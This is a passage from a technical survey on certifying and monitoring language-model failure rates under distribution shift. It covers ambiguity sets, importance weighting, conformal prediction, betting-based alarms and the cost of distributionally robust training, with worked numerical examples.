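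On survey data from later years, up to 2018, the gradient-boosted model got substantially worse while the other two held steady. It had relied too much on the number of home visits by health workers, which changed a lot over time. The breaking points had therefore identified the weakest model using only the 2015 data. But they had also ranked logistic regression well above the random forest, and the two did about equally well in later years. Breaking points compare models under each model's own worst-case shift, which may be very different from the shifts that actually occur.

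The comparison also depends on what the adversary may do. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) defines a breaking point with separate penalties for reweighting data and for altering it. On an income-prediction task, a model trained against altered inputs was the most stable when the penalty for altering data was low, and a model trained to focus on its highest losses was the most stable when the penalty for reweighting was low. For prompts, reweighting would correspond to changes in what people ask, and altering to changes in how they word it. A developer who reported only one breaking point could choose the penalties to make either model look more stable.

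### One topic grows from 1% to 5%

A modest shift shows how much the type of set matters. Suppose one topic grows from 1% to 5% of traffic and all other topics shrink in proportion. The density ratio is 5 within the topic and about 0.96 elsewhere. If all the failures were in this topic, the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, half the rate the developer considers acceptable. The table compares the size of this shift with the breaking points.

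| Measure of shift | Breaking point, 3,000 clean prompts | Breaking point, 30,000 clean prompts | Size of the topic shift | Bound from the smallest set that includes it (3,000 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.009 | 0.0099 | 0.04 | 4.1% |
| KL (nats) | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.041 | 2.0% |
| Chi-square | 0.081 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 1.4% |
| Highest density ratio | 10 | 100 | 5 | 0.5% |

With 3,000 prompts, the topic shift is beyond the breaking point for all three divergences. The KL guarantee of 1% no longer applies, and it wouldn't apply after 30,000 clean prompts either. But the set of all distributions with a density ratio of at most 5 includes the shift and gives a guarantee of 0.5%.

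The KL set does badly here because, at a radius of 0.041 nats, it also includes the earlier twentyfold growth of a rare group, which can raise the failure rate to 2%. The guarantee must therefore allow for a 2% failure rate, even if the developer only wants to cover the growth of a topic.

A KL limit can work better than a density-ratio limit when a rare group of prompts becomes much more common. Suppose a group that makes up one prompt in 100,000 becomes a hundred times as common, perhaps because a puzzle goes viral. This adds at most about 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate, and the KL divergence is 0.0036 nats, so the KL guarantee of 1% still holds. But the density ratio is 100, so a certificate based on a limit of 5 or 10 no longer applies. Neither kind of set covers new prompts, so a developer who expects them needs a set based on another measure, such as total variation.

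It therefore makes more sense to choose the divergence and the radius together. A developer can list the shifts the certificate should cover, make each candidate set just large enough to include them, and compare the resulting bounds. But the lowest bound comes from the set that leaves out the most dangerous shifts, so the developer needs a reason to believe those shifts won't happen.

How easily a shift can overturn a statistical finding depends on which kinds of shift are permitted. *The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) measures how easily this happens in four small datasets with nearly identical regression slopes and p-values. In one of them, a general shift of about 0.77 nats reduces the slope to zero, but no change in the distribution of the explanatory variable alone can do so. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) adds that if any shift is allowed, a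 very small one is usually enough to overturn a finding.

### Is any radius arbitrary?

When the developer picks the radius and publishes only the bound, a certificate with a radius of 0.014 nats is no more meaningful than one with 0.14. The developer could have picked either, and a small radius makes any model look safe.

Reporting a breaking point answers part of this question by leaving the judgement to the reader. Namkoong and colleagues compare this to the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Sceptics suggested that some hidden factor, such as a hormone, might cause both. Researchers showed that such a factor would need to be unrealistically strong to explain the data. They didn't have to prove that no such factor existed, because readers could decide whether one that strong was plausible.

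But the developer still chooses the acceptable failure rate and the type of set. One way to reduce that freedom is to publish a bound that holds at every distance. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) describes an approach that replaces the radius with a target loss and limits how fast the loss can grow as the distribution moves away from P. The dual formula for KL gives such a bound for the running example:

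R(Q) ≤ 0.39% + 0.43 · KL(Q, P), for every Q.

This reaches 1% at 0.014 nats, as before, and 2.2% for the growth of the topic. A lower starting point requires a steeper slope, such as 0.17% plus 1.0 times the divergence. Readers can substitute the shift they expect.

Choosing the size of the ambiguity set requires a sense of scale, which general rules of thumb don't provide. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating a finding as unstable if a shift of less than about 0.5 nats could reverse it. To pass that test with an acceptable failure rate of 1%, a model would need a failure rate below one in a trillion trillion. When failures are rare, the KL shift needed to reach the 1% limit is always small, because it only has to move 1% of the probability. It is more useful to compare shifts with concrete changes in traffic. For example, a shift of 0.014 nats is the same size as one topic growing from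 1% to 3.1% of traffic, or one language growing from 50% to 58%.

Past drift can supply such comparisons. Media requests in ChatGPT grew 4.4-fold over 26 months, and this growth alone amounts to a KL divergence of at least 0.065 nats. That is more than four times the KL breaking point, so the KL guarantee is unlikely to last for two years on a similar product. A density ratio limit of 10 would have allowed for this growth, if the mix of media requests stayed the same.

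Past drift is a limited guide to the future. It has to be measured over periods as long as the certificate is meant to last. The growth in media requests works out to only 6% a month, so a radius based on monthly changes would have looked generous but failed within the first year or two. There are also few past shifts to learn from. If the next shift is as likely as any earlier one to be the largest, the chance that it exceeds all m earlier ones is 1/(m + 1). A tester therefore needs 19 past shifts to reduce that chance to 5%, which for yearly certificates means about two decades of logs.

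Even this calculation assumes that the next change will resemble earlier ones. But a developer may add a feature, enter a new market or cut prices, and old logs contain no prompts from users of a feature that didn't exist yet. Developers usually know about such changes before users do, so they should widen the set or test again without waiting for drift to appear in the data.

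## What can prompts from deployment add?

Before release, a developer has to guess how the prompts will change, but after release the logs contain the prompts that users send, so the developer can estimate the change instead of allowing for the worst one. The simplest method is to test the model again on a random sample of these prompts and calculate a new Clopper-Pearson bound. This is hard to improve on if an automatic judge is accurate and cheap to run. OpenAI's deployment simulation used real conversations in much the same way.

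But judging the outputs often takes the most work. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that wants a language model to summarise clinical notes. The hospital can test the model on notes that another hospital has published with human-written summaries. Its own recent notes, which are the prompts from deployment, have no such summaries, and they may include more cases of flu or heat exhaustion, depending on the season.

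### Reweighting old results

Importance weighting multiplies each old result by its density ratio w(x), so results on prompts that became more common count for more. To estimate the ratios, a tester can train a classifier to tell the two collections apart, as in the two-sample tests described earlier. If η(x) is the probability it gives that prompt x came from deployment, and it was trained on n_P tested and n_Q deployed prompts, then

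w(x) = (n_P/n_Q) · η(x)/(1 − η(x)).

With equal numbers of old and new prompts, a prompt that the classifier rates 80% likely to come from deployment has a ratio of 4. Small errors in this probability matter most when it is close to 100%, since 95% gives a ratio of 19 and 99% gives a ratio of 99. *KMM-CP* (2026) warns that these estimates are sensitive to the classifier's calibration, and that the weights vary wildly when the two collections barely overlap. It instead chooses the weights directly, so that the weighted old prompts match the new ones in the kernel features that MMD compares.

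Rejection sampling uses the weights to select an ordinary, unweighted sample from the old prompts. The tester picks a number b at least as large as the highest ratio and keeps each old prompt with probability w(x)/b. The kept prompts follow the deployed distribution, so any standard bound applies to them. On average, only n/b of the n prompts remain. In the earlier example where one topic grows from 1% to 5% of traffic, b is 5, and the tester keeps all 30 of the topic's prompts and about 570 of the other 2,970. If none of these 600 failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.5%.

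The worst-case calculation with a density ratio limit of 5 gave the same 0.5% without using any deployed prompts. When the test finds no failures, any failures the model does have could all be in the topic that grew most, so we can learn only the highest ratio from the deployed prompts. Deployed prompts help more when the test has found failures. With 30 failures in the 3,000 prompts, the worst-case bound is 6.8%. If those failures are spread evenly over the topics, about 6 of them remain among the 600 kept prompts, which give a bound of 2.0%.

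Another measure of what reweighting costs is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

with the sums running over the tested prompts. It is roughly n divided by 1 plus the chi-square divergence. In the earlier example of a rare group that becomes twenty times as common, n_eff is still about 2,200 out of 3,000, whereas rejection sampling keeps only 150. It is tempting to put 2,200 into the 3/n rule and claim a bound of 0.14%. That would be wrong, because this shift can raise the failure rate to 2%. The effective sample size describes the noise in a weighted average of losses that the test has seen. It says nothing about failures the test missed.

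### Prompt Risk Control's shifted bound

Zollo and colleagues mainly wanted to help developers choose a system prompt with a guarantee on its risk. They also extended the guarantee to cases where users' queries shift, provided the developer has scored queries from the old distribution and unscored queries from the new one.

1. A classifier trained on embeddings estimates the density ratios, and a method from earlier work puts an interval around each one. With 95% confidence, all the true ratios lie inside their intervals. The midpoints serve as the weights.
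2. Rejection sampling with these weights selects a subset of the scored queries. Its distribution is close to the new one, but not identical, because the weights are estimates.
3. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov bound limits the loss at every quantile of this subset's distribution, again with 95% confidence.
4. A correction allows for errors in the weights. If the widest interval has width ε, the share of responses with a loss below any given value can be off by at most ε/(1 − ε), so the bound moves to a higher quantile.

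By a union bound, the result holds with 90% confidence. Suppose the subset has 600 queries and ε is 0.1. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov step then allows for 5 percentage points of error and the correction for another 11, so the bound on the median is the loss at about the 66th percentile of the subset. The correction is larger than necessary. A midpoint is never more than half an interval from the true ratio, so ε could be replaced by ε/2, which would roughly halve the correction. The method gives no bound if ε is 1 or more.

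In an experiment from 2023 to 2024, Zollo and colleagues applied this to Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model that is weak by current standards. They had 40,000 scored queries from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and 38,961 unscored ones from its red-team data, in which people tried to elicit harmful responses. They used 8,000 of these to train the classifier. They measured loss as a toxicity score from 0 to 1 and aimed to bound its median on the red-team queries.

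| | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Bound that ignores the shift | 0.00078 |
| Bound corrected for the shift | 0.01541 |
| Measured on held-out red-team queries | 0.00083 |

The ordinary bound failed, but only by 0.00005. The corrected bound held and was about 19 times the measured value. That is still useful to someone who only needs the median to be below 0.025, but the experiment is a mild test. Red-team queries barely changed the median toxicity, and a median can stay near zero while almost half the responses are bad. The score also measures abusive language more than harm. In one red-team example, the model politely offered to help poison a water supply, a response that would probably not count as toxic. And because the scorer was automatic, the team could have scored the red-team responses directly, as it did to get the measured value.

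The fourth step is a serious problem for rare failures, because its correction would add a percentage point to the failure rate even if every interval were only 0.01 wide. A pass/fail test can avoid this correction by using the upper end of each interval as the weight. The true weighted failure rate can't exceed the rate calculated with these larger weights, so the tester can count only the failures that survive rejection sampling, apply Clopper-Pearson to that count out of all 3,000 prompts, and multiply the result by b. If that count is zero, this gives b × 0.1%.

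The intervals are valid only if the two densities vary smoothly, with a constant the tester has to choose. They also describe the density ratios of the embeddings, so they miss any change in the prompts that the embedding doesn't capture. The unscored queries must be a random sample of the prompts the guarantee is meant to cover. Last month's log meets this condition for last month's traffic, but meets it for next month's only if the distribution of prompts stays the same.

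### Keeping large weights under control

Large density ratios cause the same problem for conformal prediction. The ordinary method scores the correct answers to a set of calibration questions, with higher scores for answers the model considered less likely. It then sets a threshold that about 90% of those scores fall below. For a new question, it returns every answer that scores below the threshold. Under covariate shift, a weighted version counts each calibration score in proportion to its density ratio. It also reserves weight for the new question's correct answer, whose unknown score it treats as infinite. If the reserved weight exceeds 10% of the total, the threshold is infinite too, and the method returns every possible answer.

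This happens easily with text, because a prompt from a new domain can have a far higher ratio than any calibration prompt. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ratios from embeddings rather than from the text, and replaces the new question's weight with the largest weight among the calibration questions. If all the weights are equal, its method reduces to the ordinary one.

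The reserved share then lies between 1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1). With a 90% target, the method always returns every answer if n_eff is below 9, and the reserved share never forces it to if n_eff is at least 81. So the sets become less informative when few old questions resemble the new ones.

The cap weakens the guarantee, though. The original weighted method has an exact coverage guarantee if the ratios are known. Lin and colleagues guarantee only 90% coverage minus a weighted sum of total variation distances between score distributions, and calculating that sum would require the correct answers to the new questions. They also bound the sum by a constant times the distance between embeddings, but a tester doesn't know that constant either, for the same reasons as with L.

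The experiment covered 16 open models answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Calibration used one of 17 subjects and testing used another, for all 272 ordered pairs. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had pairs with coverage well below the 90% target, and several models fell short in more than half the pairs. The new method raised every model's median coverage and left far fewer pairs below the target, with modestly larger answer sets. The biggest gains came where ordinary coverage was worst, while pairs that already met the target hardly changed. This is good evidence that the method's weights respond to the shift between subjects, since enlarging every set would have changed all the pairs. But some pairs still fell short, and each question had only six possible answers, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a chatbot that writes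 free text.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) also weights calibration data with a domain classifier, and includes a test on detecting language models' hallucinations. Both its method and the ordinary one came close to the target on average, but the ordinary method's results varied more across mixes of topics. That variation matters to a developer whose product has one particular mix.

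### When outcomes keep arriving

Some systems get feedback on the quality of each response soon after giving it, for example from a reviewer who checks every answer. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) uses this feedback to set a threshold for each prompt that the response's risk score should exceed only 10% of the time. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is known only after the response. If the threshold is above 0.5, the system abstains or asks for a review. Any answer it gives with a risk above 0.5 therefore exceeds the threshold, so this should happen on no more than about 10% of prompts.

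The threshold comes from past scores, with more weight on past prompts whose embeddings are close to the current one. If the current prompt is unlike the past, the rule shifts weight towards the most recent prompts. After each outcome, it also adjusts a level a, which is the share of past scores allowed above the threshold:

new a = a + γ · (10% − v),

where v is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.02, a violation lowers the level by 0.018, which raises the threshold and makes the system more cautious. Any other outcome raises the level by 0.002. Nine of these cancel one violation, so the level stays put only if violations make up 10% of outcomes.

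The level can't drift far either. Below zero, the threshold is infinite, no score can exceed it, and the level rises again. Above 1, every outcome counts as a violation and the level falls. Adding up the adjustments over T prompts shows that the average violation rate differs from 10% by at most

(0.9 + γ)/(T · γ),

or 0.46 percentage points after 10,000 prompts. The weights appear nowhere in this argument. The guarantee would hold if the rule chose them at random, and it needs no assumption about the prompts at all. Gibbs and Candès proved the same result for an earlier method in 2021. It follows that good long-run results say nothing about whether weighting similar prompts helps.

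A guarantee on the long-run average also allows stretches with many violations. Over any K prompts, the violation rate is 10% plus the fall in the level divided by K · γ, so a rate of 20% over 120 prompts requires the level to fall by 0.24. If the level has climbed close to 1 during a long easy period, about 56 violations in a row can follow before the threshold becomes infinite. The guarantee is also slow to become informative about rare failures. With a target of 0.1% and the same γ, it takes about 51,000 outcomes to guarantee that the average is within 0.1 percentage points of the target.

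Opoku and Banahene do have a bound for individual prompts, at a fixed level of 10%. The chance of a violation is at most

10% + 2 · Λ · D,

where D is the average distance from the current prompt to the past prompts, using the rule's weights, and Λ limits how fast the distribution of risk scores can change with distance. The system can calculate D, but nobody knows Λ, and the paper states that the bound isn't a computable certificate.

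So the case for the weights depends on experiments, and the results were disappointing. On synthetic streams with sudden shifts, PromptShift-CRC had a violation rate of 9.0% just after a shift. The rate was 8.8% for a rule with the same online update that simply used a short window of recent prompts, and 7.9% for DtACI, an earlier method that combines several step sizes. Without the online update, PromptShift-CRC's rate was 21.4%. With the update, its long-run average was on target, but its rate still reached 18.6% in the worst run of 120 prompts.

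The results were similar with real outputs. When GPT-2 continued 4,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the rate after a shift was 9.5% for PromptShift-CRC and 9.3% for a long window. On MMLU every method met the target, but the thresholds were so high that the system would have abstained or asked for review on at least 99.9% of questions. PromptShift-CRC's one advantage is that it doesn't require anyone to choose a window. The best window was short on the synthetic streams and long on the toxicity data, and PromptShift-CRC always did better than the worst window.

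Opoku and Banahene's explanation is that embeddings group prompts by topic, and topic is a poor guide to risk. With their standard settings, the weights were also nearly uniform. A prompt from the most toxic quarter of the data received only 1.03 times as much weight from other prompts in that quarter as from the rest. Making the weights less uniform did not consistently help.

They also tested whether a rise in the distance between new and old prompts warns of violations. On MMLU, the tenth of prompts farthest from past prompts had 2.4 percentage points more violations than the rest. On the toxicity data with GPT-2, the farthest tenth had 4.4 points fewer. A novelty score can identify unfamiliar prompts, but it doesn't reliably predict violations.

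### Betting against the certificate

A more reliable alarm watches the failures themselves. The difficulty is that a developer who recalculates a 95% bound every day will sooner or later see a false alarm. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, avoid this with a betting game. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model fails more often than the certified rate c. After each judged response, the wealth is multiplied by

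1 + λ · (v − c),

where v is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the response. If the chance of failure never exceeds c, the wealth can't grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the developer looks.

In the running example, c is 0.1%. If the gambler sizes the bets for a failure rate of 0.5%, each failure multiplies the wealth by 5 and each success multiplies it by about 0.996. The alarm then goes off if there are two failures in about the first 57 prompts, or three in about the first 460. If the true rate is 0.5% from the beginning, the alarm takes between 740 and 1,140 judged prompts on average. If the rate is only 0.2%, it takes at least 7,700 on average, even with bets sized for that rate. If a model receives ten million queries a day and the developer judges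 a thousand of them, the developer might need about a day to notice a failure rate of 0.5%, and the model would fail around 50,000 times in that day.

A late change takes longer to detect. After 3,000 clean prompts, these fixed bets would have reduced the wealth to about 0.000006, and the gambler would need roughly 3,000 further prompts to recover the loss. Timans and colleagues adapt the bets to recent results, which shortens the delay. In their experiments, on images and ship turbines rather than language models, alarms based on betting kept false alarms within the limit. A simple running average of the losses reacted faster but raised too many false alarms. Timans and colleagues also stress that under an arbitrary shift, no such method can guarantee anything about the future. The absence of an alarm means only that the evidence so far is not strong enough to trigger one.

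The test requires the chance of failure to stay below c given everything that came before. If failures cluster within conversations, one failure makes the next more likely, so the wealth can grow even when the overall rate is 0.1%. Judging one random response per conversation mostly avoids this.

Judging enough responses is the main expense. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce it by combining an automatic judge with a smaller number of human checks. Suppose the judge flags 2% of a large batch of responses. People then check another 1,000 and find 15 failures, while the judge flags 25 of the same 1,000. The estimated failure rate is 2% + 1.5% − 2.5% = 1%. This estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is, but it is precise only if the judge and the people usually agree. Methods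 that use no human checks must make assumptions about the accuracy of their predictions, and these are difficult to verify.

This monitor compares the average risk since release with the risk before it, and raises an alarm if the increase exceeds a set tolerance. This average is slow to reflect a late change. If the failure rate is 0.1% for nine months and 1% in the tenth, the average is only 0.19%.

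### When should an alarm void a certificate?

The answer depends on what the alarm detects. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) designed an alarm to test a certificate for a system that looks up documents and returns a set of possible answers. The certificate limits how often the set misses the correct answer, and the gambler bets that it misses more often than that. Dubey and Huo replayed a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, switching subject after 500 questions. The alarm went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 replays where a separate audit had found the shift harmful, and in none of the 222 replays where the shift was harmless or there was no shift.

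Other alarms test exchangeability, which roughly means that the order of the data carries no information. They respond to any change, including harmless ones. When Dubey and Huo altered the scores in three ways that left every miss the same, their own alarm went off in 0.3% of cases and an exchangeability test in 14% to 97%. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) ran such a test on models that forecast real time series. It went off in all 135 runs on uncorrupted data, when exchangeable data should have set it off in about 7 at most. Consecutive forecasts overlap, so their errors are related. The automatic response to these alarms then multiplied one spike in the error by about 12. A developer should therefore try an alarm on traffic known to be fine and also test the planned response to it.

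An alarm that the failure rate has exceeded the certified limit should void the certificate, since it is direct evidence against the claim. But the alarm has to compare the failure rate with that limit, not with an earlier failure rate. If the certified limit is 0.5% as long as no topic grows more than fivefold, a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% doesn't contradict the certificate.

The certificate also stops applying if the prompts leave the ambiguity set, for example because a topic grows sixfold, even if failures haven't increased. *WATCH* (2025) describes an alarm that adapts to mild covariate shift and is designed to distinguish changes in the correct answers from inputs unlike any in the calibration data. Either kind of shift would void a certificate based on density ratios, but a rise in a general novelty score is only a reason to judge more responses.

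Changing the system itself can push the miss rate above its target. When Dubey and Huo replaced the 1.5-billion-parameter model with one of 0.5 billion and kept the old threshold, the miss rate was 16.4% against a target of 10%. With a threshold calibrated for the new model, it was 9.9%. A developer can detect such changes without statistics by comparing a digital fingerprint of each component with the certified version, and can void the certificate as soon as one differs. In another of their experiments, such a check reduced the share of queries that had an excessive miss rate after a change. The share fell from 29.8% to 0.4%.

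Every replacement certificate adds another chance of error. Dubey and Huo point out that with 100 independent certificates at 95% confidence, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one is wrong. They therefore divide one error budget among all the certificates, including any that the developer calculates and then discards. If the budget is 5% and each certificate's share is inversely proportional to the square of its position in the sequence, the first gets 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%. With 3,000 clean prompts for each certificate, the corresponding bounds would be 0.12%, 0.16% and 0.27%.

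## What does the extra robustness cost?

When a guarantee has to cover shifted prompts, the bound may be too loose to act on, a system built for the worst case may do worse on ordinary prompts, and the developer may need more data or computing time. The corrected bound in Prompt Risk Control was about 19 times the toxicity that Zollo and colleagues measured, which was loose but still usable. Conservatism is the usual term for how much more cautious a robust bound or decision is than it needs to be for the shifts that occur.

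### Worst-case rates put models in the same order

If the test is pass/fail and the ambiguity set is an f-divergence ball, the looser bound can't show which of two models will cope better with new prompts. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that in this case the model with the lower failure rate under P also has the lower worst-case failure rate, until the worst case reaches 100%.

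For example, suppose model A fails in 0.1% of cases and model B in 0.2%. The adversary can raise a failure rate with the least reweighting by giving all failing cases the same weight, so the worst case depends only on the original failure rate. Within a KL radius of 0.1 nats, the adversary can raise A's rate to 3.75%. Raising B's rate to 3.75% takes less reweighting because B starts closer to it, so the adversary can use the rest of the radius to raise B's rate further, to about 4.6%.

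The same reasoning works for any f-divergence and any two failure rates, as long as B's ordinary rate is below A's worst case. If B's ordinary rate is at or above A's worst case, B's worst case is higher than A's, because any positive radius lets the adversary raise a rate that is strictly between 0% and 100%. Once A's worst case reaches 100%, so does B's, and the robust score can no longer distinguish them.

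A robust certificate of this kind is still a valid bound, but it doesn't help compare models. A developer who picks the model with the lowest worst-case failure rate also picks the one with the lowest ordinary failure rate, even if all of that model's failures are in one fast-growing topic. The theorem doesn't apply to graded losses, because two models with the same average harm score can have different variances. It also doesn't apply to sets that let the adversary change only the mix of topics, or only the prompts and not the responses to them.

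### Blocked releases and unanswered questions

Suppose a developer releases a model only if its worst-case failure rate is at most 1%. Since the worst-case rate depends only on the failure rate under P, this rule is equivalent to a stricter limit on the rate under P. The table shows that limit for several ambiguity sets, and how many prompts a tester must run without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the model meets it.

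| Shifts the rule must cover | Highest failure rate under P that passes | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | About 300 |
| Density ratios up to 5 | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| Chi-square up to 0.1 | 0.084% | About 3,600 |
| KL up to 0.1 nats | One in six million | About 18 million |
| Total variation up to 0.1 | No rate passes | No number is enough |

A model that fails on one in a million prompts could never pass the KL rule, however long the test ran. Yet if no prompt became more than five times as common after release, and no new prompts appeared, the model would fail on at most five in a million. In that case, the developer would be holding back a model about two thousand times safer than the rule requires. A developer under pressure to release could instead shrink the radius until the model passed, but the guarantee to users would then cover only smaller shifts.

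For a system that may decline to answer, a loose bound leads to more abstentions. Suppose a model may be wrong in at most 10% of the answers it gives, even after the distribution of questions it answers shifts by a KL divergence of 0.1 nats. Ignoring sampling error, its error rate before the shift must be at most 1.7%. Suppose also that the model is wrong on 1% of the half of questions where it is most confident, on 10% of the next three-tenths and on 40% of the rest. Without a shift, it can answer the top 80% of questions with an error rate of 4.4%. To meet the 1.7% limit, it can answer only roughly the top 50%. Out of every hundred questions, it now declines 30 that it would have answered, 27 of them correctly.

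The same choice applies to a safety filter, except that extra robustness there means refusing more harmless requests. Even protecting named groups can greatly reduce how many questions a model answers, as happened with Qwen3-4B under Salem and colleagues' group method.

### Training for the worst case

A developer can also use DRO to train a system, to try to improve its worst case. Ordinary training aims for the lowest average loss, so training with a different aim generally leads to a higher average. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) shows that, under mild conditions, DRO trades the average loss against a measure of how sharply the loss can rise when the distribution changes. According to *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample* (2021), decisions made for the worst case are less sensitive to errors in the assumed distribution than decisions that minimise the average over the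 sample.

For classifiers, this trade can be a bad one. A small change to a classifier usually leaves its number of errors the same, so the error count gives little guidance for training. Developers therefore train on a smoother loss, such as cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. Hu and colleagues proved that with unlimited data and a completely flexible model, DRO training on the usual smooth losses leads to the same predictions as ordinary training, at least on inputs that have nonzero probability under the worst-case distribution.

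Real training uses limited data and less flexible models. Hu and colleagues showed that for models that output a single number, as most yes-or-no classifiers do, any solution DRO training settles on is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss reacts more strongly to examples the model gets badly wrong, so the model also becomes more sensitive to outliers, such as mislabelled examples. The resulting model is robust as measured by the smooth loss, but it doesn't necessarily make fewer errors after a shift.

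*DORO* (2021) tested whether outliers explain why DRO often performs poorly. On the original dataset, DRO's accuracy was low and jumped up and down during training, although its loss fell steadily. DRO became accurate and stable when the researchers removed the outliers. The problem returned when they added new ones. *Contextures* (2025) shows the same pattern on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, where ordinary training was much steadier.

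CVaR, for example, trains on the examples with the highest losses, and wrong labels tend to produce high losses. If 2% of the labels are wrong and training concentrates on the worst 10% of examples, mislabelled examples can make up as much as a fifth of that 10%.

*DORO*'s remedy, as described in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024), is to discard the worst-fitting examples at each training step and apply DRO to the rest. This improved both accuracy and stability. However, an example with a high loss isn't necessarily an outlier. It could be a correctly labelled example of a rare kind of request, which developers use DRO to protect.

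Certificates are similarly sensitive to labelling mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks three good responses as failures in a test of 3,000, the ordinary bound rises by 0.16 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.26%. The KL bound at 0.1 nats rises by roughly 1.2 points, from 3.75% to about 4.9%. A person has to check the worst cases, because a tester can't discard them without also discarding the failures that the certificate is supposed to count.

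### Restricting shifts to groups

Hu and colleagues' own remedy is to take away most of the adversary's freedom. The developer sorts the training data into groups, and the adversary may change only how common each group is, much as in the subpopulation sets described earlier. The earlier chi-square bound then applies to groups instead of individual prompts. For a small radius r, the worst-case error rate is

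average error rate + √r · (standard deviation of the groups' error rates).

The worst-case failure rate can rank models differently from the average. Suppose one model fails 2% of the time in each of ten equally common topics. A second model fails 1% of the time in nine of them and 6% in the tenth, so its average is lower, at 1.5%. With a radius of 0.5, the worst case is 2.0% for the first model and about 2.6% for the second.

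To test the remedy, Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on eight small datasets in three ways: ordinary training, DRO that could reweight any example, and DRO that could reweight only groups. The groups were either the classes or subcategories that the team made by merging classes. The table shows four of the 12 comparisons, with a KL radius of 0.5 nats. The worst case is the highest error rate that changing the groups' shares can produce within that radius.

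| Dataset and groups | Average error: ordinary / any example / groups only | Worst-case error: ordinary / any example / groups only |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), classes | 15.3% / 15.4% / 18.7% | 30.4% / 30.4% / 19.1% |
| Phishing websites, classes | 6.1% / 6.4% / 6.0% | 7.6% / 8.2% / 6.5% |
| Satellite images, classes | 25.2% / 30.8% / 32.2% | 39.5% / 47.9% / 39.6% |
| Letters, subcategories | 17.5% / 28.0% / 34.2% | 52.1% / 60.1% / 43.0% |

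DRO that could reweight any example had a higher average error than ordinary training in all 12 comparisons, and a lower worst-case error in only two. Restricting the reweighting to groups reduced the worst-case error in 11 of the 12, but also raised the average error in 11. On the satellite images, the average error rose by seven points and the worst-case error did not fall. On the letters, the average error nearly doubled, while the worst-case error fell by nine points.

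Such a trade is worthwhile only if the groups' shares move far enough. On the income data, the group-based model's error rate is 3.4 points higher than the ordinary model's if nothing changes. Error rates change in proportion to the class shares, so the group-based model makes fewer errors once the shares have moved more than about a quarter of the way to the ordinary model's worst case. If a developer expects less movement than that, the ordinary model is the better choice.

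The test also somewhat favours the remedy, because Hu and colleagues measured the worst case with the same groups, divergence and radius they had used in training. A developer who guesses the wrong groups would probably gain less. To choose the radius, Hu and colleagues suggest estimating both the average error and the spread between groups, then deciding how to trade one against the other.

The evidence from hospitals is less encouraging. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tried to improve predictions for the patients for whom medical models perform worst. They used records from three databases, the largest with 212,140 patients, and grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity. The five prediction tasks included whether a patient would die in hospital or be readmitted within 30 days.

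The team compared ordinary training on all patients with four alternatives: training a separate model for each group, sampling every group equally, choosing models by their worst-group performance, and using five versions of DRO. With few exceptions, none of these beat ordinary training, whether measured on all patients, on the worst group or on each group separately. For predicting deaths in the largest database, DRO's only benefit was slightly better-calibrated probabilities for patients aged 75 to 90. When patients were grouped by age, DRO made predictions worse, especially for younger patients.

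If a model is no better for any group, it is also no better when the population shifts to any other mix of those groups, provided that the patients within each group stay the same.

Hu and colleagues' gains probably came partly from moving the cut-off between classes. On the income data, the group-based model's average and worst-case error rates are almost equal, so it makes errors about equally often in both classes. A classifier can achieve this by predicting the rarer class more readily. Shifting a cut-off would not improve the results of Pfohl and colleagues' models, which were judged on the quality of their predicted probabilities and on how well they ranked patients by risk.

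Small groups also limit what reweighting can do. The largest database had 8,189 Black patients, of whom about 160 died in hospital. Giving those records more weight increases their influence on the model but adds no information. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that better predictions for such groups may require more data or less noisy measurements.

Group DRO can also fail when a large network fits every training example. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves group DRO nothing to correct, even if the network does much worse on new data from one group. Developers therefore need regularization, such as penalizing large weights or stopping training early. Pfohl and colleagues tried stopping when the worst group's results on held-out patients no longer improved, and two of their DRO versions adjusted for group size because small groups can overfit at a different rate.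 Even with these precautions, DRO was no better than ordinary training.

### Implausible worst cases

Much of the conservatism comes from guarding against distributions that no one expects to encounter. De Klerk, Kuhn and Postek (2018), in *Distributionally robust optimization with polynomial densities*, point out that the worst distribution in most standard ambiguity sets puts all its probability on a few isolated points. Such a distribution is almost always inconsistent with the data.

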